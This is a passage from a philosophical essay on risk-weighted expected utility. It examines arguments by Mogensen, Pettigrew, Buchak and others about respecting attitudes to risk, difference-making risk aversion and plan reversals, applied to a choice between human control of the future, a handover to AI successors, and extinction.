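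Buchak has defended such a principle by imagining an observer behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which person they are and therefore chooses cautiously. This observer would give the minority future 2.15 even if everyone else knew who the victims were. But Nebel shows that treating uncertainty about who one is like any other risk can lead to choices that everyone affected opposes. Suppose one policy gives Cat an even chance of 24 or 56 and gives Dan 32 for certain. Another gives one of them 52 and the other 24, and each is equally likely to get the 52. At k = 2, both people score the first policy at 32 and the second at 31. The observer, who has an equal chance of being either person in either state, scores the first at 30 and the second at 31, and so chooses the policy that Cat and Dan both like less.

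### Two people who agree

The two procedures can also disagree about what to do for people whose attitudes to risk we know. In the 2022 working paper version of his article, Mogensen considers two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have k = 2. We can leave each of them with a welfare of 5, or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Flipping the coin raises total welfare from 10 to 11 whichever way it lands, so impartial risk aversion favours it. But the coin flip is worth 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so their individual scores add up to 5.5, compared with 10 if we leave things alone.

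A critic could reply that the coin flip is worse because it creates inequality, so we can favour the preference they share by valuing outcomes differently. In the published article, Mogensen uses a case to which this reply doesn't apply. He adapts it from Nebel, who built on Simon Blessenohl's 2020 proof that a similar conflict arises among people with different attitudes to risk. In this case, each of two people gets a different pair of the four Allais gambles.

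| Tickets | Gamble E: Afryea | Gamble E: Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea | Gamble F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 90–99 | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Under F, Afryea is certain to get $1 million and Beom-seok has a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Under E, Afryea gives up that certainty for a chance of $5 million, and Beom-seok has an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Anyone with the usual Allais preferences would choose F in either person's place.

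With the utilities used earlier (0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes), F scores higher than E for both people when k = 2. Whichever ticket comes up, E and F produce the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Under both gambles, total welfare is 3 for tickets 90 to 99 and 1 for all other tickets. Impartial risk aversion therefore gives both gambles a score of 1.02 and permits us to choose E, even though both people would prefer that we choose F.

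Concern for equality can't break the tie between E and F, because they are equally unequal for every ticket. Nebel proves that the same problem arises for any theory that, like REU, lets outcomes common to two options affect the choice between them. Under any such theory, two people with the same attitude will sometimes both prefer one gamble to another that differs only in which of them gets which outcome.

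### The conflict with consequentialism

If we want to respect Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk, it seems we should choose F. Mogensen argues that a consequentialist can't agree, if consequentialism means that only the value of outcomes determines what we ought to do. His argument needs two modest assumptions:

- Two outcomes are equally good, other things being equal, if they contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare.
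- If one gamble's outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to prefer the other.

The first assumption implies that E and F turn out equally well whichever ticket comes up. The second then implies that a consequentialist must be indifferent between them, so a preference for F must rest on something besides the value of outcomes. The argument applies to utilitarians and to people who give priority to the worse off or value equality, because it doesn't depend on a particular formula for adding up welfare.

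Mogensen thinks the missing consideration is respect for persons. Buchak defends her cautious default for future people by saying we should take only risks that no one could reasonably reject. That idea fits contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that right actions are those we can justify to each person. Mogensen also compares ignoring someone's attitude to risk with paternalism, which means acting for another person's sake without treating their will as authoritative. Paternalists usually believe they know better, but someone who overrides a reasonable attitude to risk can't use that as an excuse.

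Another option is to keep consequentialism but change what makes outcomes good. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, compares a policy that gives two people 5 each with a policy that gives one of them 10 and the other 0, where each is equally likely to get the 10. Respect for their preferences favours the gamble if both enjoy risk and the equal split if both dislike it. On Cibinel's assumptions, the unequal outcome must then be better than the equal one if they enjoy risk and worse if they dislike it. Their attitudes to risk don't change anyone's welfare in either outcome, so the value of an outcome would have to depend on more than welfare.

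Cibinel finds that any theory that adopts this solution either fails to respect the value of welfare in an important way or gives some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when no risk is involved. In a handover, the solution would also bring back the problem of designed attitudes, since designers could make an AI-led future count as better without making any of the successors happier.

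One could also take the conflict as evidence against risk aversion. Bradley (2022) shows in *Impartial evaluation under ambiguity* that very weak conditions of rationality and sympathy require an impartial observer to be neutral towards uncertainty. Cibinel replies that returning to expected utility wouldn't be enough to resolve the conflict, because people who follow it can still be cautious about their own welfare if their utility rises more slowly than their welfare does.

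### What do we have to justify?

Pettigrew's argument for extinction uses the impartial procedure. He subtracts the total suffering in each future from the total happiness, then applies the risk function to the result. He recognised in his 2022 paper that this can mean overriding everyone's preference. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly cautious, with k = 1.4. Either Ann faces a coin flip between 12 and −8 and Bob gets 0, or Bob faces the coin flip and Ann gets 1. Ann prefers to take the flip herself, since it is worth 2 to her. Bob also prefers that she take it, since it is worth about −0.42 to him and he would otherwise get 0. But total welfare is one unit higher if Bob takes it, however the coin lands, so the impartial procedure chooses that option.

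Pettigrew answers that any plausible decision theory, including the expected utility theory that longtermists use, would favour the higher total, so the example can't count against risk aversion in particular. He attributes the conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk. That explanation doesn't fit Afryea and Beom-seok, who have identical attitudes to risk.

His 2023 reply to Mogensen, *Utilitarianism and risk*, offers a defence that does apply to them. Pettigrew argues that we must justify to other people our choice of risk function, and not, or at least not primarily, the action we choose. If the people affected complain that we chose an option they all disliked, we can answer that we used an attitude to risk they accept but applied it to everyone's welfare, while each of them was thinking about their own.

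Mogensen doesn't find this persuasive. If we choose E, we can tell Afryea and Beom-seok that it has the highest possible score by their own risk function. But F ties with E under that risk function and every other. Our defence would be the same if they had been reckless, so it can't show that we took their caution into account.

Pettigrew could use people's shared preference to break ties, and so choose F. That tie-break wouldn't help if E also gave each person an extra 0.001 units of welfare whichever ticket came up. Both people would still prefer F, but E would have the higher total in every state, so Pettigrew would have to choose E. His only explanation would again be that he cares about the total.

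That explanation is coherent, but it makes the appeal to other people's attitudes look odd. Afryea's k describes how she handles risks to her own life. She might want a different level of caution about the sum of her welfare and Beom-seok's. Someone who would never gamble with her own future can consistently be indifferent between the minority future and the all-or-nothing one, because her own chances are the same in both. Mogensen therefore seems right that respect for people's caution supports the individual procedure. This counts only against Pettigrew's stronger conclusion.

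### People who may never exist

Pettigrew could try to restate his argument using the individual procedure, but that procedure needs a welfare level for each person in every outcome. In the cases so far, the same people have existed in every outcome, whereas extinction, survival and a handover lead to different populations. If Csaba exists in only some outcomes, he has no welfare level in the others, so his risk-weighted score is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it.

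Expected utility has the same gap if we try to add up each possible person's expected welfare. But a utilitarian can use the expected total instead, which counts only the people who exist in each outcome. This loses nothing, because the two methods agree whenever both are defined. Under REU they don't agree, and switching to the total means giving up the person-by-person method that respect seemed to require.

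We could count only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen considers this perfectly reasonable, and would treat effects on everyone else as part of a more impersonal side of morality. But almost everyone who might live in the long-run future may never be born, so respect for people's attitudes to risk would then have little bearing on how we evaluate that future.

Another repair is to assess people's prospects on the assumption that they exist. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey include this idea in their theory of fair distribution in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (2016). They imagine helping a couple move before the birth of their only child, who is equally likely to be a girl or a boy. In one place the child will have a welfare of 60 either way, while in the other a girl will have 40 and a boy 80. They think we clearly should choose the place that guarantees 60.

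Risk aversion on behalf of individuals can't explain that judgement, because each child's welfare in either place is certain if that child exists. The girl, for example, would get 60 in one place and 40 in the other. The two children's scores add up to 120 in each place. Impartial risk aversion does favour the guarantee, by 60 to 50 at k = 2, although Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reach their verdict through a concern for fairness. The long-run future is similar in that a great future and a suffering-filled one would contain mostly different people, so hardly anyone would face a gamble between the two.

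Their theory is also limited to choices that don't change how many people exist, and it uses expected welfare, so it can't settle whether extinction is better than survival. Voorhoeve later extended the approach in *Equality for Prospective People* to decisions about whom to bring into existence, again out of concern for equality.

### How adding a good life can lower the score

Mogensen tests a version of this repair that allows for different numbers of people. We first group the outcomes by who exists in them. For each possible population, we calculate every member's risk-weighted welfare, assuming that population exists, and add up the results. We then apply the risk function again to the populations' totals. When the same people exist in every outcome, this is the same as the individual procedure.

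The philosopher Timothy Luke Williamson supplied a counterexample. It has three equally likely states, and everyone has k = 2.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3, gamble G | State 3, gamble H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists | 1 |

G and H are the same except that in state 3, H adds Csaba, who has a life worth living. It would be very strange to prefer G out of respect for any of these people.

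Under G, each state has its own population, with total welfare 4, 10 and 10, so the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method treats them as a single population with uncertain welfare. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These values add up to 5.25, so the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding Csaba lowers the score by about a third.

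The score drops because of Csaba's presence, not his welfare. Adding him gives two states the same population, so the method discounts Afryea's and Beom-seok's gambles separately, although their welfare adds up to 10 in both states. This lowers the score unless Csaba's life in state 3 is worth at least 20, twice as much as the best life anyone else could have. Impartial risk aversion avoids this problem, giving H a score of 6.78, slightly above G.

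The mistake comes from applying the risk function twice. Under expected utility we can replace a group of outcomes with their average and get the same answer, but under REU the answer depends on how we group the outcomes, so we have to apply the function once, to fully described outcomes. Mogensen knows of no other principle that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed.

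### Could non-existence have a welfare of zero?

Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists has a welfare level of zero. Mogensen accepts that this would undermine his argument, but finds the view incredible. Using an analogy from the philosopher John Broome, he says that someone who never exists has no welfare level, just as logic has no temperature.

This view is easy to confuse with the ordinary use of zero on a welfare scale. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey set zero at a life that the person living it would, after ideal reflection, consider neither better nor worse than never having existed. Their zero describes a life someone actually has, without assigning a quantity of welfare to a person who never exists.

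If we do assign zero, the individual procedure can reproduce the earlier results. Suppose human control carries a 10 percent chance of a suffering-filled future, and only one set of people could live in each kind of future. The people of the modest future have a 90 percent chance of existing and together contribute 0.9² × 30 = 24.3. The people of the suffering-filled future have a 10 percent chance and contribute −0.19 × 100 = −19. The sum is 5.3, which is exactly the impartial score. The handover's score of −13.5 also matches its impartial score. On the same assumption, Pettigrew's figures hardly change, so his argument for extinction still holds.

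But many different sets of people could live in each kind of future, because who is born depends on countless small accidents. Suppose each kind of future has ten equally likely sets of people, with nobody in common. Each set in a modest future has a 9 percent chance of existing, so together the ten sets contribute only 10 × 0.09² × 30 = 2.4. The ten sets who might suffer contribute −19.9, slightly worse than before. The score for human control falls from 5.3 to −17.5, although the chance of each kind of future and the total welfare in it have not changed.

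On the zero-welfare view, good lives count for almost nothing if there are enough possible populations. A great future worth 100 that was certain to happen would score 1 if a hundred equally likely populations might live in it. If that future instead had a 99.9 percent chance, and a future as bad as the first is good had a 0.1 percent chance, certain extinction would score higher once each future had more than about 500 possible populations. An almost certainly wonderful future would then rank below extinction merely because we couldn't predict who would live in it. The view can therefore save the argument for extinction only by making it far too strong.

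### Human-led, AI-led and empty futures

On the impartial reading, all the earlier comparisons stand, including those with the empty future, which has a total value even though it has no people. Pettigrew's argument for extinction can also be made, subject to the doubts about his numbers. But someone who uses this reading has to defend caution about the world's total value directly, and can't justify it by appealing to the caution that future people would want us to show on their behalf.

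If we count only the prospects of people certain to exist, we can compare human control with a handover for everyone alive today. Those who expect to live through a handover could reasonably object that it exposed them to a greater risk of a terrible life. But we can't make this comparison for most of those affected, because AI successors would exist only after a handover and many future humans would exist only without one.

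The gap matters most for extinction, because nearly all the happiness and misery in Pettigrew's model is that of people who would live more than a century from now. These people wouldn't exist if humanity went extinct, so risk aversion on their behalf can't rank extinction above survival unless we assign them zero welfare in that outcome. The revised method that sorts outcomes by population can also rank extinction above survival, but only where each future has its own population and the method gives the same score as the impartial one. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk might incline someone towards extinction only if they had already rejected consequentialism, in which case they wouldn't be among the longtermists Pettigrew was addressing.

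## Should one avoid a bad world, or avoid having made the world worse?

Someone who cares about the world's total value can be cautious about how the world turns out, whoever is responsible for it, or about whether their own choice makes the world worse than it would otherwise have been. So far, we have compared human control and a handover using the first kind of caution. For the second, which philosophers call difference-making risk aversion, we pick a default, usually doing nothing, and subtract the value the world would have had under that default from its value under the choice. We then apply the risk function to these differences.

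Under expected utility, both methods rank options the same way, because the expected difference in utility between two options equals the difference between their expected utilities. With risk aversion, the two methods can rank the same options in opposite orders.

### Benevolence and making a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Someone who wants to make a difference may instead prefer a worse outcome because they would do more good in it. In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide and hopes it is severe, because he could then save six people instead of two, although 14 others would die instead of one. His hope does no harm as long as he can't affect the landslide. But when the results of our actions are uncertain, wanting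 to make a difference can also change what we do.

Suppose a donor thinks each of two charities has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to the better one has the higher expected value, but splitting the money might cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25 percent. Many donors would split it and call this risk aversion. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if the donors dislike risk in what they themselves achieve.

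Their main objection uses a coin toss. The table gives the value of the world under three options and the difference each makes compared with doing nothing, where x is a small positive number.

| Option | World's value, heads | World's value, tails | Difference, heads | Difference, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

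A gives an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20 + x, where x is positive. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any level of value and more likely to reach the highest. If we apply REU to the world's value at k = 2, B is ahead by x/4. But if we apply it to the difference made, A scores 10 and B scores (20 + x)/4, so A is ahead as long as x is below 20. Someone with this attitude would choose an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20 over an even chance of a world worth 10 or 39. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference can't come from benevolence alone.

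Their second objection concerns people acting together. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but also does harm equal to half a life. The risky project saves four lives or none, with equal chances, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. At k = 2, a donor who considers only the difference they make themselves values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1. Both donors therefore choose the safe project and together do 3 lives' worth of good, although they would have been certain to save 4 if both had chosen the risky one.

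Talking it over wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, because each would choose the safe project whatever the other planned. Two donors who were just as cautious about the total could agree to take the risky projects, since each would want to if the other did. Rio and Renzo could solve the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people, and suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary benevolence.

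They don't claim that difference-making preferences are always wrong. They suggest that many people who have them want their own lives to be meaningful, which is understandable but differs from wanting the world to be better. They doubt that this motive is coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent.

### How the two attitudes rank charitable causes

In 2023, the researcher Laura Duffy compared these attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study of where donors should give. It distinguished three kinds of risk aversion:

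- "avoiding the worst", an aversion to bad states of the world, which the study modelled with REU
- difference-making risk aversion, which it modelled partly by applying REU to the change a donation makes
- ambiguity aversion, or caution about actions whose probabilities are unclear

The table gives some of the study's results at moderate levels of risk aversion. Each point stands for a factor of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of risk-weighted benefit per $1,000 spent, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The projects to reduce existential risk are hypothetical, and their effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

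| Project | Risk-neutral | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, with ambiguity aversion | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, safer project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bed nets against malaria | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier project ranks first for a donor who wants to avoid bad worlds. It ranks last for a donor who wants to be sure of making a positive difference, because it will probably achieve nothing and might make a catastrophe more likely. Cage-free campaigns do well under every attitude to risk, because hens are probably sentient and the campaigns have a good record. Difference-making risk aversion can also favor some projects over others within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24 percent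 chance of success has about the same expected value as bed nets, but a low-to-moderate aversion to achieving nothing at least halves its relative value.

A small amount of this aversion is enough to change the ranking. A risk-neutral person choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000 takes the gamble if the chance is above 1 percent. Rethink Priorities found that someone who is averse to making no difference and needs a chance of at least 3 percent should not fund any of its existential-risk projects. That person's k is only about 1.3 for a risk function of the form pᵏ. The moderate level in the table corresponds to needing 5 percent, or a k of about 1.5. Duffy later explained that this level came from intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents needed more than 5 percent.

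A companion report from Rethink Priorities counted only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. It found that if a project had a 45 percent chance of backfiring, given that it had any effect, even slight difference-making risk aversion made it worse than doing nothing. The report's table shows projects against existential risk becoming less cost-effective relative to other causes when donors want to avoid bad worlds, although its summary says the opposite. One such project is about 40 times as cost-effective as bed nets for a risk-neutral donor, but only about 6 times as cost-effective for a donor moderately averse to bad worlds.

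For its REU model, the main study used eight bad states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether farmed hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether farmed shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Rethink Priorities compared the harms in these states without estimating the total value of the world, so we can't tell from the results whether any state was worse than an empty world. It counted a catastrophe as the loss of a valuable future and left future suffering risks for later work. The study therefore shows how much depends on which kind of risk a donor dislikes, but not what someone averse to bad worlds should think of survival when the future might be full of suffering.

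### Handing over, and taking control back

The same contrast appears in the two-tail model. Suppose human control has a 20 percent chance of ending in a suffering-filled future, and k = 2. If we judge the options by how the world goes, the handover scores −13.5 and human control scores −16.8, so handing over is slightly better.

To judge a choice by the difference it makes, we also have to specify how the two futures are related. Suppose they are independent, so that how human rule would have gone is no evidence of how a handover would go. If human control is the default, handing over has six possible results.

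| Future under human control | Future under a handover | Difference made by handing over | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Suffering-filled | −130 | 0.20 |
| Modest | Empty | −30 | 0.16 |
| Suffering-filled | Suffering-filled | 0 | 0.05 |
| Modest | Great | 70 | 0.44 |
| Suffering-filled | Empty | 100 | 0.04 |
| Suffering-filled | Great | 200 | 0.11 |

The expected difference is +26, but the risk-weighted score is

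−130 + 0.80² × 100 + 0.64² × 30 + 0.59² × 70 + 0.15² × 30 + 0.11² × 100 = −27.5

Keeping humans in charge is the default, so it makes no difference and scores zero. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make should therefore choose it.

If AIs are already in charge and humans could take control back, every difference changes sign. The worst result is now −200, from replacing a great future with one full of suffering, and the score for taking control back is −79.5. So the same person, with the same beliefs and values, should now leave the AIs in charge.

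The next table repeats the calculation for smaller human tails.

| Chance that human control ends in suffering | World's value, human control | World's value, handover | Difference made by handing over | Difference made by taking control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −13.5 | −43.5 | −43.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | −13.5 | −36.1 | −62.1 |
| 20% | −16.8 | −13.5 | −27.5 | −79.5 |

In the first row, human control is certain to produce the modest future and scores 43.5 points higher than AI control on the world's value. Even so, someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make would not take control back from the AIs. If humans started in charge, this person would hand over control only once the human tail passed about 45 percent, while someone concerned with how the world goes would hand it over at 18.4 percent.

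A risk-averse person never scores a gamble above its expected value. The expected gain from switching one way between human-led and AI-led futures equals the expected loss from switching the other way, so at most one of the two switches can have a positive score. When the expected gain is small compared with the uncertainty, neither does. For example, suppose an AI-led future has the same probabilities as human control, 80 percent modest and 20 percent suffering-filled, and the two are independent. Switching to the AI-led future then scores −34.9, although neither future is better than the other.

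The default therefore gets a large advantage. The handover would have to be 27.5 points better in every outcome before this person accepted it, and human control would have to be 79.5 points better before they returned to it. Economists see a similar gap when people ask more to give up a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008) predict that gap with a theory that combines rank-dependent weights with uncertain reference points.

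The scores also depend on how the outcomes of the two futures are related, which nobody can observe because at most one of the futures will happen. If the conditions that would ruin human rule would also ruin a handover, the handover scores as high as −1.7. If a handover would go well exactly when human rule would go badly, its score falls to −38.3. When the futures are judged by how the world goes, their scores are the same under both assumptions.

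Instead of choosing a default, we could score the switch in both directions and prefer the one that scores higher. Handing over would then be preferred, scoring −27.5 against −79.5. But at k = 2 the gap between the two scores is always exactly twice the difference in expected utility, so this method removes the risk aversion. Greaves and colleagues warn that risk-averse comparisons made in pairs, without a fixed default, can produce cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

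### What is the caution protecting?

Someone who says that caution favours human control could mean avoiding a bad world or avoiding having made the world worse. To find out which, we can ask whether they would want humans to take over if AIs had governed for years and the chances of each future were the same as in the original choice. If their concern is for how the world goes, they should want this as long as the human tail is below 18.4 percent. If they would rather leave the AIs in charge, part of their caution was attachment to the existing arrangement. Some reasons for keeping a default concern outcomes, such as the risk that a transition causes conflict, but we can include those in the probabilities.

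The default may also be unclear. If companies and governments keep letting AIs make more decisions without choosing to hand over control, doing nothing could lead to an AI-led future. Difference-making risk aversion would then count against stopping the process, which is the opposite of what most people who appeal to caution want.

A supporter of human control can reply that people are specially responsible for harm they cause. On this view, leaders who hand power to AIs help cause a future full of suffering if one results, whereas leaving humans in charge would not make them responsible in the same way for an equally bad future. Greaves and colleagues don't assume consequentialism and accept that morality may involve more than benevolence. They discuss the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of Jim, who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Most philosophers think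 Jim should shoot, but many also think he has a strong moral reason not to. Greaves and colleagues see less room to defend difference-making preferences this way, because people who have them often mean to act from benevolence.

Someone who appeals openly to responsibility avoids that objection, but difference-making risk aversion is a poor measure of responsibility for harm. It counts a loss of 30 when a handover leads to an empty future and human control would have led to a modest future, even if the handover hurt nobody. It also treats the default as something nobody caused. But a company that has spent years moving decisions to its AIs can't claim that it did nothing to bring about the resulting AI-led future, and a government with a duty to protect people is responsible for some of the harm it fails to prevent.

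How much this responsibility should count depends on how much worse off it would leave everyone else. If the human-led future has a 20 percent chance of going terribly wrong, the handover scores only 3.3 points higher when judged by how the world goes, so even a slight extra reluctance to cause harm could justify keeping humans in charge. If that chance is 40 percent, the handover scores about 40 points higher, and leaders who still refused would expose everyone to a much worse prospect to avoid causing harm themselves.

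## Does the rule give sound advice when the choice is spread over time?

The comparisons so far treat the choice between human control and a handover as a single decision. Governments and companies would more likely make it in stages, learning as they went. Someone who uses REU can then make a plan and later abandon it, even though their values haven't changed and they foresaw everything that has happened. They can also have reason to refuse free information. Both problems arise because REU violates an axiom called independence, and this is the main objection to the rule.

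### Independence and the case for expected utility

Suppose two options have the same result if an event occurs and differ only if it doesn't. The sure-thing principle, a version of independence, holds that the shared result shouldn't affect which option we choose. If the event occurs, our choice makes no difference, so it seems we should consider only what happens if it doesn't. EU obeys the principle but REU violates it. Buchak accepts the violation because a rule that obeyed the principle couldn't accommodate the Allais choices.

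The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes EU as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Pettigrew, who later used REU in his argument about extinction, defended EU in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016). He argued that EU can accommodate every preference that REU can if we describe outcomes more finely. A prize from a risky gamble then counts as a different outcome from the same prize received for certain. The new utility of the gamble's prize is its old utility multiplied by its weight under REU and divided by its probability.

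In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything a person wants. The table adapts her example, with k = 2.

| Outcome | Probability | Old utility | New utility | New utility if all old utilities are 3 lower | New utility if all old utilities are 5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
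| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Moving the zero point shouldn't change anyone's preferences, but here it moves the best outcome from last place to second and then to first. Buchak concludes that the new utility mixes up how much a person values an outcome with how they feel about risk. Mogensen cites a different proposal by Stefánsson and Bradley, who keep EU but let people assign utility to chances as well as results. This dispute matters little for a choice about handover, because if Pettigrew is right, a cautious person follows EU with unusual utilities and every ranking stays the same.

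Pettigrew's other argument does count against REU. Consider a bet worth 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, the opposite bet, and a guaranteed 50. Under EU, all three are worth 50. Under REU at k = 2, each bet is worth 25 and the guarantee is worth 50. Once the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for EU and 6,250 for REU, whichever way the coin lands. Pettigrew proves that anyone who departs from EU could adopt different valuations that would be closer to the truth whatever happens.

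Buchak replies that errors about bad results matter more to a risk-averse person than other errors do. She also thinks decision theory should rank options and needn't estimate how they will turn out. But she concedes that we can't then see REU as an attempt at accurate estimates in the ordinary sense. So the handover's score of −13.5 at k = 2 is not a forecast of the harm it would do, and its expected utility of 30 is the better forecast.

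Under EU, we can calculate the value of a handover if the successors are honest and its value if they are not, then combine the two using only the probability of honesty. Rachael Briggs raises the practical difficulty that this usually fails under REU, because the weight of each outcome depends on all the others. Buchak answers that we can still separate the cases when every outcome in one ranks above every outcome in the other. For example, we could consider all the suffering-filled futures separately from the rest. But honest and dishonest successors might each produce any kind of future, so a risk-averse person has to evaluate those two cases together.

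### How finely should we describe the future?

Grouping outcomes can also change a risk-weighted score, as it did in the example with Csaba. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. At k = 2 it scores 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 by itself, so combining the two worse outcomes gives a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2. The score falls to 4/9, although the chances of 0, 1 and 2 are the same as before.

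Buchak accepts that we should apply REU only to complete outcomes, which specify everything the person cares about. For someone who cares about the total value of the world, that means its whole history. The four kinds of future are much coarser than that. In the two-tail model, human control with a 10 percent chance of a suffering-filled future scores 5.3 at k = 2. Suppose the modest future, worth 30, is really an even chance of a future worth 10 and a future worth 50. Human control then scores

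−100 + 0.90² × 110 + 0.45² × 40 = −2.8

which puts it below the empty future. If the great future is likewise worth either 60 or 140, the handover falls from −13.5 to about −19.6, so human control stays ahead of it. For a risk-averse person, replacing an average with the range behind it can only lower the score. The empty future has no such range, since it is worth exactly zero. Coarse models therefore tend to make populated futures look too good beside it, while their comparisons between two populated futures may be less distorted.

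The same problem weakens the intuitive support for REU. Thoma and Weisberg point out that someone guaranteed $1 million may still fall ill or lose the money. They replace each prize in the Allais choices with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on a utility of 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which they consider implausibly small. At k = 2, the certain million now scores 0.887 and the risky alternative 0.900, so REU no longer favours the cautious choice. With this spread, they found no value of k that reproduces both common preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do, but a person would then have to be almost certain that life with the million would be better than life without it.

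Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, suggests more realistic curves. A million dollars makes a very good life likely but leaves a small chance of a bad one, while life without it will probably be fine and might be great. With lopsided curves like these, and with $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, she recovers the usual preferences at k = 2 and a spread of up to 0.17. She also argues that people take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value. They reason that one option risks nothing, and REU captures that reasoning even if it wouldn't apply to real money.

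This second answer is convincing about the thought experiment, but every option for the long-run future carries risk, except perhaps a future with no one in it. A preference for certainty therefore gives little guidance on whether to keep humans in charge. The case for REU has to rest on the more general idea that worse outcomes deserve extra weight.

### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose there is an even chance that a great future, worth 100, will arrive whatever we do. If it doesn't, we must choose either a modest human-led future worth 70 or a handover to AI, which has an 80 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of one worth 0. We can make a plan now, before we know whether the choice will arise.

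Planning to hand over gives an overall 90 percent chance of 100 and a 10 percent chance of 0. Planning to keep humans in charge guarantees at least 70, with an even chance of 100. At k = 2 the scores are

hand over: 0.90² × 100 = 81

keep humans in charge: 70 + 0.50² × 30 = 77.5

So we should plan to hand over. Then we learn that the great future won't arrive by itself. Human control now scores 70, and the handover scores 0.80² × 100 = 64, so we should keep humans in charge after all.

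| Option | EU beforehand | EU when the choice arrives | REU beforehand | REU when the choice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 90 | 80 | 81 | 64 |
| Keep humans in charge | 85 | 70 | 77.5 | 70 |

We have learned only that the choice has arisen, which is the case the plan was made for. A risk-neutral person would hand over at both times. The reversal happens for any k between about 1.6 and 2.8, which covers much of the range Buchak considers reasonable.

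The shared possibility has this effect because it is good. Suppose the other half of the probability led instead to a suffering-filled future worth −100. Beforehand, keeping humans in charge would score −57.5 and handing over −59, so the plan would match the later choice. This follows from the earlier result about shared dangers. Someone with a risk function of the form pᵏ has no reason to change plans after escaping a disaster that was equally likely under both options, but may have a reason after missing a windfall that was possible under both.

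Decision theorists distinguish three ways to handle such reversals. A naive chooser plans to hand over and later does the opposite. A sophisticated chooser foresees the change of mind, treats the later decision as fixed, and chooses the best option now given that decision. A resolute chooser adopts the better plan and keeps to it.

Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that preferences like these can lead people to reject a strategy that would have turned out better in every state of the world than the one they choose. Suppose, in the handover example, that a sophisticated chooser can either sign a binding agreement to hand over if the choice arises, or leave the matter open and receive a bonus of 3 whatever happens. Leaving it open scores 77.5 + 3 = 80.5, because the chooser foresees keeping humans in charge. Signing scores 81, so the chooser signs. But leaving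 it open, taking the bonus and then handing over would have been 3 units better than signing in every state.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to reject a better strategy that is available, but denies that this one was available to a sophisticated chooser. On one view of agency, a person is a series of selves at different times, and the present self can influence later selves but can't choose for them, so no self could have chosen the whole strategy. On another view, the person who exists over the whole period makes the choice. Such a person can choose resolutely, leaving the matter open and then handing over when the time comes, which scores 84. Buchak admits that REU can't be combined with both sophisticated choice and the claim that rationality governs a person's conduct over time. She suggests that resolute choice may be better if a person's successive selves have a unity that separate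 people lack.

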